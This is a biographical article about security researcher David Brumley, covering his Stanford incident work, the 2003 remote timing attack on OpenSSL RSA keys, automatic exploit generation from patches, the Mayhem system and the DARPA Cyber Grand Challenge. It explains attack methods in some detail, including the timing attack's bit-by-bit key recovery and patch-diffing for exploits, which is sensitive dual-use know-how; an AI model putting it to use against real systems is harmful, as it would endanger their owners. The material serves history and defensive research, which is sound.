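# David Brumley: security researcher, Carnegie Mellon professor and co-founder of ForAllSecure (later Mayhem Security)

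## Education and work at Stanford, 1998 to 2003

David Brumley is an American computer security researcher who has spent his career on programs that find and exploit flaws in other programs. He started out handling computer break-ins at Stanford University, then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, became a professor there, and co-founded ForAllSecure, later renamed Mayhem Security. According to his speaker biography at the conference organiser AI Engineer, he is still a Carnegie Mellon professor and is also chief AI and science officer of Bugcrowd, through which organisations pay outside hackers to report flaws.

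Readers need a few terms to follow his work. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not intend. For example, a program might set aside room for a 64-character file name but never check the length, so a longer name overwrites whatever is next to it in memory. An *exploit* is an input or program that uses the vulnerability to carry out an attack, such as a file name whose extra characters make the machine run the attacker's commands. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, such as a line that rejects long names. Security researchers call a vulnerability with no patch yet a *zero-day*, and one with a public patch an *N-day*. N-days remain useful to attackers because many people install patches late.

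Vendors mostly ship a program as a *binary*, the machine code that a computer runs, and don't release the readable source code. *Fuzzing* means running a program on a large number of generated inputs and watching for crashes. It would find the file-name flaw quickly, because a long random name will often crash the program. *Capture the flag* is a hacking contest in which teams earn points by breaking into prepared systems and often by defending them.

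### The security office

Brumley trained as a mathematician. He received his bachelor's degree from the University of Northern Colorado in 1998 and his master's in computer science from Stanford in 2003 (Carnegie Mellon University, 2013). He worked in Stanford's computer security office for most of the time between the two degrees. The notice for *Perspectives on Distributed Denial of Service Attacks*, a Stanford talk he gave with two consultants (Brumley, de la Garza and Seiden, 2000), describes him as an assistant computer security officer who had handled over 1,000 incidents. A later profile, SC Media's *Dr. David Brumley*, omits "assistant", gives his years of service as 1998 to 2002 and puts the number of incidents in the "thousands". The two additional years could account for the higher number. Both figures come from biographical notes, and neither explains what counted as an incident.

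In his 1999 article *invisible intruders*, Brumley explained rootkits, the toolkits that intruders install after taking full control of a machine. A rootkit replaces the commands an administrator would use to look around, so that the file-listing command leaves out the intruder's files and the process-listing command leaves out the intruder's programs. Most of Brumley's detection methods relied on the intruder's carelessness. An administrator could list a directory by a second route and compare the results, look for log files that had suddenly shrunk to nothing, or try the rootkit's default password. He conceded that none of these methods works against a properly installed rootkit. In that case, the administrator needs a cryptographic fingerprint of every system program, made in advance and stored offline.

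The other article, *tracking hackers on IRC* (Brumley, 1999), proposed a way to identify intruders. System logs can lead back to an account at an internet provider, but the account may be stolen or shared by a whole household. Brumley suggested looking for further evidence on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a network of text channels where many intruders spent their time. They often left automated chat programs running on the machines they had broken into, and the programs' configuration files listed friends, alternate nicknames and other hacked computers. Chat traffic was almost never encrypted, so an administrator could, after consulting the legal department, record it and read everything. Brumley kept a file on each intruder and wrote that he had several times learned someone's exact age, name and location this way. He called a logged boast about a break-in "a full confession".

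He also wrote SULinux, short for Stanford University Linux, and RID, the Remote Intrusion Detector. RID searched a network for machines on which an attacker had secretly installed software for flooding other sites. It recognised four such programs, and only if the attacker had left their default network ports unchanged, according to Packet Storm's download page, *rid 1 0.tgz*.

### The attacks of February 2000

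On 7 February 2000 a flood of traffic made Yahoo unreachable for hours. (Some accounts of Brumley's career misdate this attack to 2002.) Over the next few days eBay, Amazon, CNN and other large sites went down in the same way. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, someone uses many machines under their control to send a computer more data than it can handle. In *Distributed Denial of Service (DDoS)* (2000), a question-and-answer sheet for the public, Brumley and Joel de la Garza compared the effect to busy telephone lines on Mother's Day. De la Garza, a consultant at the security firm Securify, had earlier worked on Stanford's security team.

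Attackers had used one of Stanford's computers against eBay. Brumley described the case that June on a conference panel, which Computerworld covered in *Denial-of-Service Victims Share Lessons Learned* (2000). It was a 700-megabit-per-second "smurf" attack, in which the attacker sends a request to every machine on a network and forges the victim's address as the sender, so that all the replies go to the victim. Forged addresses make such traffic very hard to trace afterwards, but Stanford happened to have logging in place, so his team could go back through the records and contact the sites that the traffic was coming from. The FBI investigated. Brumley advised other companies to keep logs before anything happens, because with law enforcement "you have to give them a case they can prosecute".

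He also followed the advice in his IRC article. He found people discussing the Yahoo attack on Stanford's public chat server and passed transcripts to the FBI. De la Garza was watching the same channel early on Sunday 13 February, when visitors to RSA Security's website began reaching a hoax copy on a hacked computer at a South American university. The hoax page included the words "owned by coolio" and a reference to Brumley's chat nickname, since he had joined the channel by then too. Two days later the FBI was looking for Coolio and two others known as Mafiaboy and Nachoman. A Justice Department official quoted in The Battalion's *FBI seeks hackers in Web attacks* (2000) would not call them suspects.

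Coolio was Dennis Moran, a 17-year-old in New Hampshire. When police arrested him in March 2000, CBS News' *Teen-Ager Charged With Hacking* reported that he admitted breaking into several websites but denied any part in the floods. The first charges concerned the site of the anti-drug programme DARE, where he had posted a picture of Donald Duck with a syringe in his arm. In January 2001 he pleaded guilty to three misdemeanours. He was sentenced to a year in custody and 15,000 dollars in restitution, and by then the list of machines he had entered included three Army servers and one Air Force server, according to Government Executive's *Teen convicted of hacking military computers* (2001). He was not convicted of attacking Yahoo or eBay. According to an Associated Press story reprinted in InfoSec News' *Hacker "Coolio" to work on jail PC's*, he had bragged about those attacks but later said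 he was joking, and prosecutors charged a Canadian teenager with them.

The Canadian was Mafiaboy, a 15-year-old from Montreal. He too had claimed several attacks in chat rooms, and investigators had located his home by 15 February, but they waited two months to arrest him. Officials explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Hacker Case Arrest Belies Real Challenge, Experts Say* that they first had to establish that he was not one of dozens of people making bogus claims. Network logs from the University of California, Santa Barbara, where a programmer had found a physics department computer bombarding CNN, helped them do so. Even then, the first charges covered only the CNN attack.

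So Brumley's 1999 remark about confessions was too strong. Chat records were good for identifying the person behind a nickname, and in Moran's case they helped lead the FBI to a real intruder, but they were poor evidence of what that person had done. Moran went to jail for crimes other than the attack Brumley had set out to trace.

### The timing attack on OpenSSL

Brumley's best-known work from Stanford is an attack of his own, which he devised with the cryptographer Dan Boneh. Brumley and Boneh (2003), in *Remote Timing Attacks Are Practical*, showed that someone on the same network as a web server can recover its secret key just by timing its replies. They presented the paper in August 2003 at the USENIX Security Symposium, where it won a best-paper award, and Brumley moved on to a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. (Billy Brumley of RIT, the Rochester Institute of Technology, is a different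 researcher who also works on leaks of this kind.)

The key is for RSA, an encryption scheme that secure websites used to set up connections. The key's owner picks two large secret primes, $p$ and $q$, and publishes their product $N$ together with a number $e$. Anyone can encrypt a message with $N$ and $e$. To decrypt a ciphertext $c$, the owner computes $c^d \bmod N$, the remainder when $c^d$ is divided by $N$. The exponent $d$ is the private key, and anyone who knows $p$ and $q$ can easily compute it from $e$. The key therefore stays secret only if nobody can factor $N$, and nobody could directly factor a 1024-bit $N$, which has about 300 digits.

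An attacker could get around the problem by timing decryptions. Paul Kocher had already used decryption times to extract keys, but researchers had applied the idea only to simple devices such as smartcards. They had reason to think servers were safe, because a server runs many processes at once, which ought to blur the times, and because common RSA software took shortcuts that defeated Kocher's method. One shortcut was to do the calculation separately modulo $p$ and modulo $q$ and then combine the results, which is up to four times faster but uses the secret factors in the arithmetic.

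Take the half of the calculation that uses $q$, and call the attacker's input $g$. The target was OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source library for encrypted web connections. OpenSSL multiplied numbers by a method of Peter Montgomery's that ends with a check: if the result is larger than $q$, subtract $q$ once more. The extra subtraction takes a little time. Werner Schindler had worked out how often it happens:

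$$\Pr[\text{extra subtraction}] = \frac{g \bmod q}{2R}$$

Here $R$ is a fixed power of 2. The probability rises as $g$ approaches $q$ from below. Once $g$ passes $q$, the remainder $g \bmod q$ drops to nearly zero, and so does the probability. An input just below $q$ should therefore take longer to decrypt than one just above it.

A second effect works in the opposite direction. OpenSSL multiplied numbers of equal length with a fast routine and numbers of unequal length with a slow one. For inputs just above $q$, the remainder is short, so OpenSSL used the slow routine and decryption took longer. Brumley and Boneh found that the extra subtractions dominated for roughly the first 32 bits of $q$ and the choice of routine for most of the rest. Their method uses only the size of the time difference, so it can detect the jump at $q$ whichever effect is larger.

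That jump is enough for a binary search that recovers $q$ one binary digit at a time, starting from the top. At each step the attacker takes the digits found so far, fills the rest with zeros, and calls this $g$. Then they set the next digit to 1 and call the result $g_{hi}$. If $q$ lies between the two numbers, their decryption times differ a lot and the digit is 0. If both numbers lie below $q$, the times are close and the digit is 1.

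A toy key shows the procedure. Let $q = 11$ and $p = 13$, so that $N = 143$ and $q$ in binary is 1011. The attacker knows that the top digit is 1 and begins with $g = 8$ (binary 1000). With $R = 16$, Schindler's formula gives these chances of an extra subtraction:

| Input | Remainder modulo 11 | Chance of an extra subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 8 | 25% |
| 12 | 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 31% |

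The attacker first compares 8 with 12 (binary 1100). The chance falls from 25% to 3%. This large gap means $q$ lies between the two guesses, so its second digit is 0. The attacker then compares 8 with 10 (binary 1010). The chance rises only from 25% to 31%, so both guesses lie on the same side of $q$ and the third digit is 1. That leaves 10 and 11, and only 11 divides 143. The real attack can also stop early. Once the attacker has the top half of the digits of $q$, an algorithm by Don Coppersmith can compute the rest.

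An attacker can easily get a server to decrypt a chosen number. When a browser opens a secure connection, it encrypts some random bytes with the server's public key, and the server decrypts them. The attacker sends a guess, $g$, in their place. (The value sent is actually $gR^{-1} \bmod N$, because OpenSSL first multiplies every input by $R$, which turns it back into $g$.) The server decrypts the guess, finds the result invalid and returns an error. The attacker records how long the error took to arrive and doesn't need the decrypted value.

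The signal is hard to detect because it amounts to only about 0.05% of the decryption time. Brumley and Boneh amplified it by timing 400 neighbouring values, $g$, $g+1$, $g+2$ and so on, and adding up the results. To reduce random noise, they timed each value seven times and kept the median. The attacker must do this for both $g$ and $g_{hi}$ for each digit, and must find 256 of the 512 digits of $q$, which takes 2 × 400 × 7 × 256 = 1,433,600 queries. A typical run against OpenSSL 0.9.7 and a 1024-bit key took about two hours, or about 200 queries a second.

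They recovered every key they tried, though for one key they needed 800 neighbouring values instead of 400 to read a stretch of digits. They used ordinary 2.4 GHz Pentium 4 computers. The attack worked against two real applications, the Apache web server with its mod_SSL module and the tunnelling program stunnel, when a single switch separated attacker and target. It also worked against Apache in another building about half a mile away, across three routers and several switches.

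"Remote" in the paper's title means across a campus. Brumley and Boneh estimated that networks whose delays vary by less than a millisecond are exposed, but they reported no trial over the open internet. The attack's details also depend on how one library implements RSA, and small changes to the software can alter them. Adding six instructions that do nothing to a test program reversed the sign of the time difference at one digit. With a copy of OpenSSL built with debugging support, they recovered the key in fewer than 359,000 queries, about a quarter of the usual number. Because a small patch can create a leak in a program that showed none when tested, they recommended building a defence into the algorithm itself rather than relying on tests.

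Such a defence, called blinding, already existed. Before decrypting, the server picks a fresh random number $r$, multiplies the input by $r^e$, decrypts the product and divides the result by $r$. The final result is the same, but the server does its slow arithmetic on a number the attacker cannot predict. In the toy key with $e = 7$, an attacker's input of 8 becomes 23 if $r$ is 2 and 50 if $r$ is 3. Blinding reduces speed by 2% to 10%. Mozilla's NSS library used it properly, and most hardware encryption accelerator cards had their own defences. Libgcrypt and Cryptlib had none. OpenSSL 0.9.7 offered blinding but left it off by default, and mod_SSL did not turn it on.

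Brumley and Boneh reported the flaw to CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to security problems. About a month later, Brumley sent a link to the paper to the OpenSSL developers' mailing list. He pointed out that several widely used applications left blinding off, apparently in part because the SSL part of the library gave them no way to turn it on. Developers of OpenSSL, mod_SSL and stunnel helped prepare patches. OpenSSL blinded RSA operations by default from version 0.9.7b, and the attack failed when Brumley and Boneh repeated it on an Apache server using that version.

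## Research, teaching and posts at Carnegie Mellon University

Brumley's doctoral adviser at Carnegie Mellon was Dawn Song, a security researcher who later moved to Berkeley. Brumley worked on analysing binaries, which doesn't require the vendor's cooperation. He described two uses for such analysis in a job talk on 6 March 2008, according to the abstract in Georgia Tech's *CS Faculty Candidate Seminar* (2010). An attacker could automatically turn a patch into an exploit, and a defender could automatically build a filter that throws out malicious inputs before they reach the vulnerable program.

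He was still a student when he gave that talk. Carnegie Mellon University dates his doctorate to 2008, but *Personal Mention* (2015), in the university's newsletter, The Piper, gives 2009. The earlier year fits better, because Brumley has written that he started as an assistant professor there in 2008. He took over Song's old office.

### Symbolic execution

Much of his research uses *symbolic execution*, which runs a program on unknowns instead of concrete inputs, then solves for inputs that reach a chosen point. Suppose a program reads a whole number $x$, multiplies it by 3, adds 1, and crashes only if the result is 22. A fuzzer that tries random 32-bit numbers has about a one-in-four-billion chance per try of causing the crash. A symbolic executor leaves $x$ unknown and carries the expression $3x + 1$ through the program. When it reaches the test, it passes the equation $3x + 1 = 22$ to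 a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions. The solver returns $x = 7$.

Now suppose the program first checks $x$ and stops if it is even. The executor follows both branches and keeps a separate list of conditions for each. The crash now requires that $x$ is odd and that $3x + 1 = 22$, and 7 still satisfies both. If the program stopped on odd numbers instead, the conditions would be contradictory and the solver would report that no value of $x$ can cause the crash.

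Twenty yes-or-no tests in a row can produce over a million paths, and loops add more. An executor that tries to follow them all runs out of time or memory.

### Exploits from patches, 2008

In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues tried to generate attacks on unpatched programs automatically, using the binaries of the unpatched and patched versions. They relied on the fact that vendors often fix a flaw by adding a missing check on the input. The new check shows where the flaw is and which inputs trigger it.

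Their main example, scaled down here from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones, is a program that reads a size $x$, adds 2 if $x$ is even or 3 if it is odd, and sets aside that many bytes of memory. An 8-bit number that goes past 255 starts again at 0. If $x$ is 254, the sum wraps round to 0, so the program sets aside no memory and then tries to use it. The patch adds a check that stops the program unless the sum is larger than $x$. Only 253, 254 and 255 fail this check, and those are exactly the inputs that trigger the bug in the old version.

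The researchers used an existing tool to compare the two binaries and list the new checks. For each check, their system built a formula describing the inputs that would reach it and fail it, then used a solver called STP to search for such an input. They then ran the unpatched program on that input to see whether it misbehaved. They had automatic detectors for three of the five flaws they tested and confirmed the other two by hand.

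They built the formulas in three ways. The dynamic method records the program running on a normal input and covers only the path it took. This gives a small formula, but sometimes no input on that path can fail the check. The static method covers all the paths through a stretch of code, so the formula can become too large to solve. The combined method follows a recorded run part of the way and then covers every path from there to the check.

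All five targets were Microsoft components with real flaws:

| Component | Effect of the generated input | Fastest method | Total time, including comparison of the binaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory routine reachable through Internet Explorer | Crash, or control after repeated attempts | Dynamic | 378 seconds |
| Web server filter | Access to protected files | Dynamic | 28 seconds |
| Network group messaging (IGMP) | Frozen machine | Combined | 186 seconds |
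| Graphics display (GDI) | Crash, or control after repeated attempts | Dynamic | 119 seconds |
| PNG image reader | Crash, or control after repeated attempts | Combined | 131 seconds |

The researchers knew of no public exploit for the web server, IGMP or PNG flaws. Comparing the binaries took most of the time in every case except PNG. Only the combined method worked on IGMP and PNG. In the IGMP case, the solver handled a formula covering 496 paths in about 20 seconds but ran out of memory on one covering 10,416.

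The times cover only the check that turned out to matter. Brumley and colleagues assumed that an attacker would have many hijacked computers and could try all the new checks at once. They did not claim their method would work on every vulnerability, and it didn't cover patches that fix a flaw without adding a check, for example by making a memory area larger.

The researchers claimed that vendors needed to rethink how they distribute patches. An earlier study had found that it took about 24 hours for 80% of the machines using Windows Update to check for a new patch. Someone who received the patch early and derived an exploit in minutes could attack other machines before they downloaded it. The researchers discussed disguising the changes in a patch, sending out encrypted patches and releasing the key later, and distributing patches faster through peer-to-peer networks.

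### The dispute over the word "exploit"

The paper got a lot of attention. In *Reverse-Engineering Exploits from Patches*, a post on his security blog, Schneier (2008) wrote that attackers had a reasonable chance of producing "a working exploit within seconds" and that Microsoft should redesign Windows Update.

Halvar Flake, a reverse engineer, objected in *Patch obfuscation etc* (2008) that the method triggers vulnerabilities but does not exploit them. Making a program crash is often much easier than achieving *arbitrary code execution*, where an attacker can run code of their choice on the target. Defences in modern operating systems made code execution harder still. He also thought the five flaws were extremely simple. A solver can set a dangerous value that comes straight from the input, but a program may instead calculate that value from a long series of earlier events. He still called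 the paper "really good".

Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) divided the work of turning a patch into an exploit into five steps:

1. Find the meaningful differences between the two versions.
2. Work out which values make the changed code run.
3. Build a file or network message that gets the program to that code.
4. Turn the flaw into code execution.
5. Adapt the attack to different versions of the target.

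Errata said the researchers had automated only the second step, which usually takes a couple of minutes. This is a little unfair, because in the IGMP experiment the formula followed a network packet from its arrival to the vulnerable routine, which is part of the third step, the one Errata considered hardest. But Errata was right on the broader point that specialists could already produce a working exploit for a major flaw within about a day of the patch, and the new method would not have saved them much of that time.

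In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Ollmann (2008) doubted that criminals would bother with the technique, because a reliable tool would be expensive to build and maintain, and the people able to build it could already write exploits by hand fast enough for their employers.

Brumley and his colleagues had partly anticipated Flake's objection. They had defined an exploit as any input that breaks a chosen safety rule, because the flaw determines what an attacker can do. A flaw that only reveals files, for instance, can't be used to run code. They had also taken control of the program in three of the five cases, by choosing what to overwrite and repeating the attack until the program's memory happened to have the layout it required.

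In a lecture at a summer school on solvers in August 2011, Brumley (2011) listed "Formalize 'Exploit'" as part of his research agenda. The following year, *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, which he wrote with Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, conceded Flake's main point. It called the 2008 definition of an exploit "more abstract" and said that the earlier system had not automatically generated exploits that take control of a program. The 2008 experiment did show that a computer could get from a patch to a dangerous input in minutes, at least for some simple flaws.

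Flake also disliked the proposed remedies. Disguised patches would be harder for the vendor to debug, and users could no longer check them for hidden back doors. If attackers found a way through the disguise, the vendor might never know. He thought encrypted patches would do little harm but not much good, because he doubted that download speed delayed installation.

### The Mayhem research system, 2012

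In 2011 Brumley and three colleagues developed a system that no longer needed a patch to generate exploits. It searched the source code of 14 open-source projects and generated 16 exploits that could take control of a program, two of them for previously unknown flaws, according to the abstract quoted in a mailing-list post by dave.

Brumley presented this work as a way to decide which bugs to fix first. In his 2011 talk *Automatically Identifying Exploitable Bugs*, he said that the Linux distribution Ubuntu had over 53,000 bugs waiting for repair. Most bugs are of no use to an attacker. Developers know a bug is dangerous if a system produces a working exploit for it, but they learn little if the system produces none, because it may have missed one.

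The Mayhem research system of 2012 did the same job without source code, so it could be used on more programs. *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) explains that source code lacks the low-level detail needed to tell whether a bug is exploitable, so even the 2011 system had to examine the running binary for that part.

Mayhem followed paths through a program and recorded the conditions for each one, as in the $3x + 1$ example. It also monitored the instruction pointer, the part of the processor that holds the address of the next instruction. If the user's input could change that address, Mayhem added conditions requiring the new address to lead to code supplied by the attacker. An input that satisfied all the conditions was an exploit. Each exploit opened a shell, a prompt at which the attacker can type commands.

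To make this work on real programs, Cha and colleagues had to handle the large number of paths. Some earlier systems explored one path at a time and restarted the program for each, repeating much of the work. Others split in two at every branch and kept all the copies in memory until it ran out. Mayhem started by splitting, but when memory filled up, it saved some of the unfinished paths to disk and returned to them later. To resume a path, it ran the program normally up to the saved point, which is much faster than repeating the symbolic execution. In a one-hour test on a Windows program, Mayhem's method was ten times faster than exploring one path at a time.

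The other problem was memory lookups that depend on the input. A program that converts text to lower case may use each character's number to look up its replacement in a table of 256 entries. If the executor considers only one character, it loses the other possibilities. If it allows the lookup to land anywhere in memory, the solver has billions of locations to consider. Mayhem first worked out the lowest and highest positions the lookup could reach and modelled only the memory between them. It then looked for patterns in the values. It could replace the 256 entries of the lower-case table with three rules: add 32 to numbers in the range that holds the capital letters, and leave those below and above it unchanged. Without this treatment of memory, Mayhem failed on 12 of the programs in the main experiment, even after several hours.

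That experiment ran Mayhem on an ordinary desktop computer against 29 vulnerable programs, 22 for Linux and 7 for Windows. Mayhem produced a working exploit for every one, the fastest in 1.9 seconds and the slowest in nearly four hours. Two of the flaws, in the Linux programs FreeRadius and Gnugol, were previously unknown, and the researchers reported them to the developers.

Mayhem's perfect score doesn't show how often it would succeed on a program picked at random, because the researchers had chosen programs they knew to be vulnerable. They also gave Mayhem hints. For ten of the programs, including six of the seven Windows ones, they based the hint on an input already known to cause a crash. When they shortened the hints for six programs, removing a single character was sometimes enough to make Mayhem miss the flaw within the time limit. The two new discoveries are stronger evidence, because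 the only hint in those cases was the length of the input.

Mayhem looked for two classic kinds of flaw, overflows of a program's temporary memory and misuse of text-formatting commands. It could not analyse programs whose parts run at the same time and interact, and it supported only about 30 Linux system calls and 12 Windows library calls. It also did not try to bypass two common defences. One loads programs at unpredictable addresses, and the other stops the computer from running data as code. Cha and colleagues expected these defences to stop many of Mayhem's exploits. They noted that Q, another system from their group, could often rewrite a blocked exploit to get past both, but they did not test the two systems together.

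dave had already complained that the 2011 system automated "trivial" problems and relied on fixed memory addresses that real machines no longer have. Much of that criticism applies to Mayhem too. Still, it had removed the need for source code at a fairly modest cost: on programs from the 2011 study, it was 3.4 times slower on average.

### Teaching, honours and CyLab

Brumley also advised the Plaid Parliament of Pwning, Carnegie Mellon's student hacking team. The team won three capture-the-flag contests in the autumn of 2010, and in August 2016 it won the one at DEF CON, a large annual hacker convention. His teaching projects also include picoCTF, a free hacking contest for school pupils.

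In 2007 Brumley won his second best-paper award at the USENIX Security Symposium, four years after the one for the timing attack. The 2007 award was for a way to find inputs that make two programs behave differently when both should follow the same communication rules. Such a difference often means that one of them has a bug. He also held a research fellowship from the security company Symantec that year. Carnegie Mellon University lists him as a 2011 recipient of the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers, the US government's highest honour for early-career researchers. In 2013 he received a Sloan fellowship, which supports promising early-career scientists.

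In January 2013 Carnegie Mellon appointed Brumley to the Gerard G. Elia career development chair in electrical and computer engineering. He also held appointments in computer science and at CyLab, the university's security and privacy institute. A grant to CyLab from DARPA, the US defence research agency, had helped pay for the Mayhem research system.

Brumley rose to associate professor and became CyLab's technical director. In July 2015, The Piper announced that he would succeed Virgil Gligor as director. Gligor was stepping down after seven years to take a sabbatical and focus on research. Brumley held the post for about two years before taking leave to work on his company, ForAllSecure. Douglas Sicker, who headed the university's engineering and public policy department, became interim director on 1 September 2017. Lorrie Cranor, who specializes in making privacy and security tools easier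 to use, became permanent director on 15 January 2019 (Tkacik, 2019, *Lorrie Faith Cranor named new director of Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab*).

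## ForAllSecure: the company, the DARPA contest and the product

Brumley founded ForAllSecure in 2012 with two Carnegie Mellon graduate students, Thanassis Avgerinos and Alex Rebert, according to Carnegie Mellon University. He took leave for the company five years later, in 2017. Accounts of its sale in 2025 name only Brumley and Avgerinos as founders, but Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* also calls Rebert a co-founder.

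The company's logo is ∀, the mathematical symbol read as "for all". Brumley explained in ForAllSecure's *Open Source Security Podcast EP. 151* (2019) that he and his colleagues think security is for everyone. In 2016 he hoped to "make it so everyone can check the security of their software", according to Tkacik's *CMU Professor To Compete in Computer Vs. Computer Hacking*. At the time, he said, only a program's developer could do that. Most testing tools needed the source code, so buyers had to trust the vendor to run the tools and fix any problems found.

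Brumley's group had already tried checking other people's software in bulk. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, Brumley (2018) described a study in which the university's research system checked 37,391 programs from Debian Linux, using three years of processor time. It caused 2.6 million crashes, traced them to 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that opened a shell. The average cost was 28 cents per bug and 21 dollars per exploit. A ForAllSecure blog post by Brumley describes the crashes as successful hacks and gives 28 cents as the cost of proving a vulnerability. Both descriptions overstate the result, because the system turned fewer than 2% of the bugs into a working attack.

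### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In 2014 DARPA, which had earlier run races for self-driving cars, announced a similar contest for computer security called the Cyber Grand Challenge. Over 100 teams entered, and DARPA gave each of the seven finalists $750,000 to prepare for the final. ForAllSecure's eight-person team spent two years building its machine, which it named Mayhem after the 2012 research system.

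The final took place on 4 August 2016 in a Las Vegas conference centre, next door to DEF CON. Each team had installed its software on a supercomputer supplied by DARPA and could only watch. The computers had no outside network connection, and data could leave only on Blu-ray discs moved by a robot, according to Communications of the ACM.

Over 96 rounds, DARPA sent the machines previously unseen binaries. Each machine had to keep its own copy of every program working, repair it if necessary, and attack the copies on its rivals' computers. The programs ran on DECREE, a simplified operating system that offered only seven basic services, far fewer than Linux does. Some contained versions of famous flaws. One machine found and demonstrated a variant of a bug in the mail program Sendmail. Researchers had written papers about the original bug because automatic tools kept missing it.

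To prove a flaw, a machine had to show that it could take control of the rival's processor or read secrets from its memory, but it did not have to do any damage. DARPA called this demonstration a "proof of vulnerability". Brumley said the agency avoided the word "exploit" because it did not want to be seen funding exploit development at universities.

The scoring rules were surprisingly hard to find. fuzyll (2016), in *The Only Winning Move*, pieced them together from contest documents and then analysed DARPA's published score data. For each program in each round, a machine earned

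$$\text{score} = 100 \times \text{availability} \times \text{security} \times \text{evaluation}$$

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the program lost functions or used too much time or memory. Security ran from 1 to 2, with 2 for a program that no rival had successfully attacked. Evaluation also ran from 1 to 2 and rose with the number of rivals the machine successfully attacked. A perfect machine would earn 400 points. A machine that did nothing would earn 200 if nobody had an attack for that program and 100 if its rivals did.

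Because availability multiplied everything else, a team could lose points by repairing a flaw. Suppose a patch slows a program enough to cut its availability to 0.9. The patched program earns 180 points. The unpatched one earns 200 if no attack succeeds and 100 if one does, so the patch is worth installing only if the chance of a successful attack is above 20%.

### How the contest machine worked

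Brumley's academic work had focused on symbolic execution, but the team got better results by combining several methods. The slow symbolic executor often reached a promising part of a program and then handed over to the fuzzer, which could try hundreds of inputs a second. A third component searched around each crash, since bugs often have others nearby. By Brumley's count, fuzzing found 67% of the bugs the machine discovered and symbolic execution found 33%. These figures understate the contribution of symbolic execution, because the fuzzer could reach some of its bugs only after the symbolic executor had reached that part of the program.

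The team had never worked on automatic patching before the contest and borrowed techniques from other researchers' papers. The machine could add general protections, which make many kinds of attack harder whether or not the program has a known flaw. When it found a bug, it could also add a safety check to the code at that spot. Brumley recalled in Cloudflare TV's *Founder Spotlight* (2022) that it usually prepared six or seven candidate patches for a flaw.

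To choose among the patched versions, the machine generated its own tests as soon as it received a program. It ran them on the original and on each patched version, and compared speed, memory use and output. The team wanted to keep the performance loss from every patch below 5%. If the loss was greater and an attack seemed unlikely, the machine kept running the flawed original. Brumley thought this testing was one of the main reasons for the win, since other teams were also very good at finding and fixing flaws.

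At the end of each round, DARPA gave every machine's patches to all its rivals, who could study or copy them. ForAllSecure planned to exploit this by hiding an attack in its own patches. A rival that examined one using QEMU, a program that imitates a computer, would have lost control of its system. DARPA then clarified that the rules did not allow this, and the team removed the attack on the last day before the contest. The team had never built its machine to examine rivals' patches, because it had regarded them as possible traps.

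### A narrow win

DARPA (2016) confirmed Mayhem as the winner the next morning, and ForAllSecure received $2 million. The table gives the final scores and fuzyll's estimate for a machine that did nothing.

| Machine | Team | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 |
| Xandra | TECHx (GrammaTech and the University of Virginia) | 262,036 |
| *Hypothetical idle machine* | | *258,500* |
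| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish (University of California, Santa Barbara) | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red (Raytheon) | 251,759 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu (Berkeley, Syracuse and Cyberhaven) | 247,534 |
| Jima | CSDS (University of Idaho) | 246,437 |
| Crspy | disekt (University of Georgia) | 236,248 |

An idle machine would have come third and won 750,000 dollars. fuzyll acknowledged that this estimate may be a little too high, since some attacks may have failed only because every rival had already patched the flaw, and those attacks would have worked on an idle machine. The result also depends on the rules, under which a machine lost security points only for flaws that its rivals could prove. fuzyll thought the game was well designed and that the strong idle score showed how hard the problem was.

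Mayhem did nothing for about the last 30 rounds of the final because it was taking too long to receive data. Communications of the ACM reports an "availability crisis" in the middle of the game, and the scores suggest that something changed early. After 30 rounds, Mayhem was about 11,700 points ahead of where an idle machine would have been, and it finished about 11,500 ahead. It built its whole advantage over an idle machine in the first third of the contest and gained nothing after that, even before it stopped playing.

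### Against human teams

DEF CON's organisers invited the winning machine to play in their own capture-the-flag contest, which started the same day and had never included a machine. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge for DARPA, expected it to come last. It finished 15th of 15 with 72,047 points. Carnegie Mellon's Plaid Parliament of Pwning won with 113,555.

Brumley pointed out that the machine was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. It finished less than 2% behind the 14th-place team, but that margin is hard to interpret because the table doesn't show what an idle team would have scored. He also described a piece of code that the Carnegie Mellon players suspected was vulnerable but couldn't exploit, because the attack depended on a combination of conditions too complicated for a person to keep track of. The machine produced an exploit in a fraction of a second.

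The two contests showed fairly clearly what automatic hacking could do in 2016. The best machine could find, prove and repair flaws in unfamiliar programs without help, which few people had seen before, but it could not yet beat any of the top human teams. Brumley thought people were better at deciding where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack. He gave the example of timing attacks, the subject of his best-known Stanford paper, and said a machine would look for timing leaks only after someone had programmed it to.

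DEF CON also gave Mayhem a black badge, which grants free entry to the convention for life. It was the first for a non-human competitor, according to CyberScoop's *Bugcrowd acquires Mayhem Security to advance AI-powered security testing*. Biographies of Brumley, including Cloudflare TV's, often list a black badge among his own honours. He told Brett in an interview in *From Research to Reality* that the human team he mentors has won about seven black badges.

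### Turning the machine into a product

Brumley had expected someone to take the technology further once it had won. But DARPA's job was to show that such a machine was possible, and for about eight months the company didn't know what to do next. It had been largely self-funded until then, and the prize money kept it going.

In 2017 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys technology from start-ups, gave ForAllSecure a two-year contract worth at least a million dollars. The work was part of Voltron, a programme to find flaws in military software, including software on Navy ships and aircraft. The contract covered only defensive uses, according to CyberScoop's *The tech behind the DARPA Grand Challenge winner*. Brumley said he had turned down several foreign military organisations that approached him. He later told Brett that most of the early government interest was in offensive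 uses, which was not the business he wanted.

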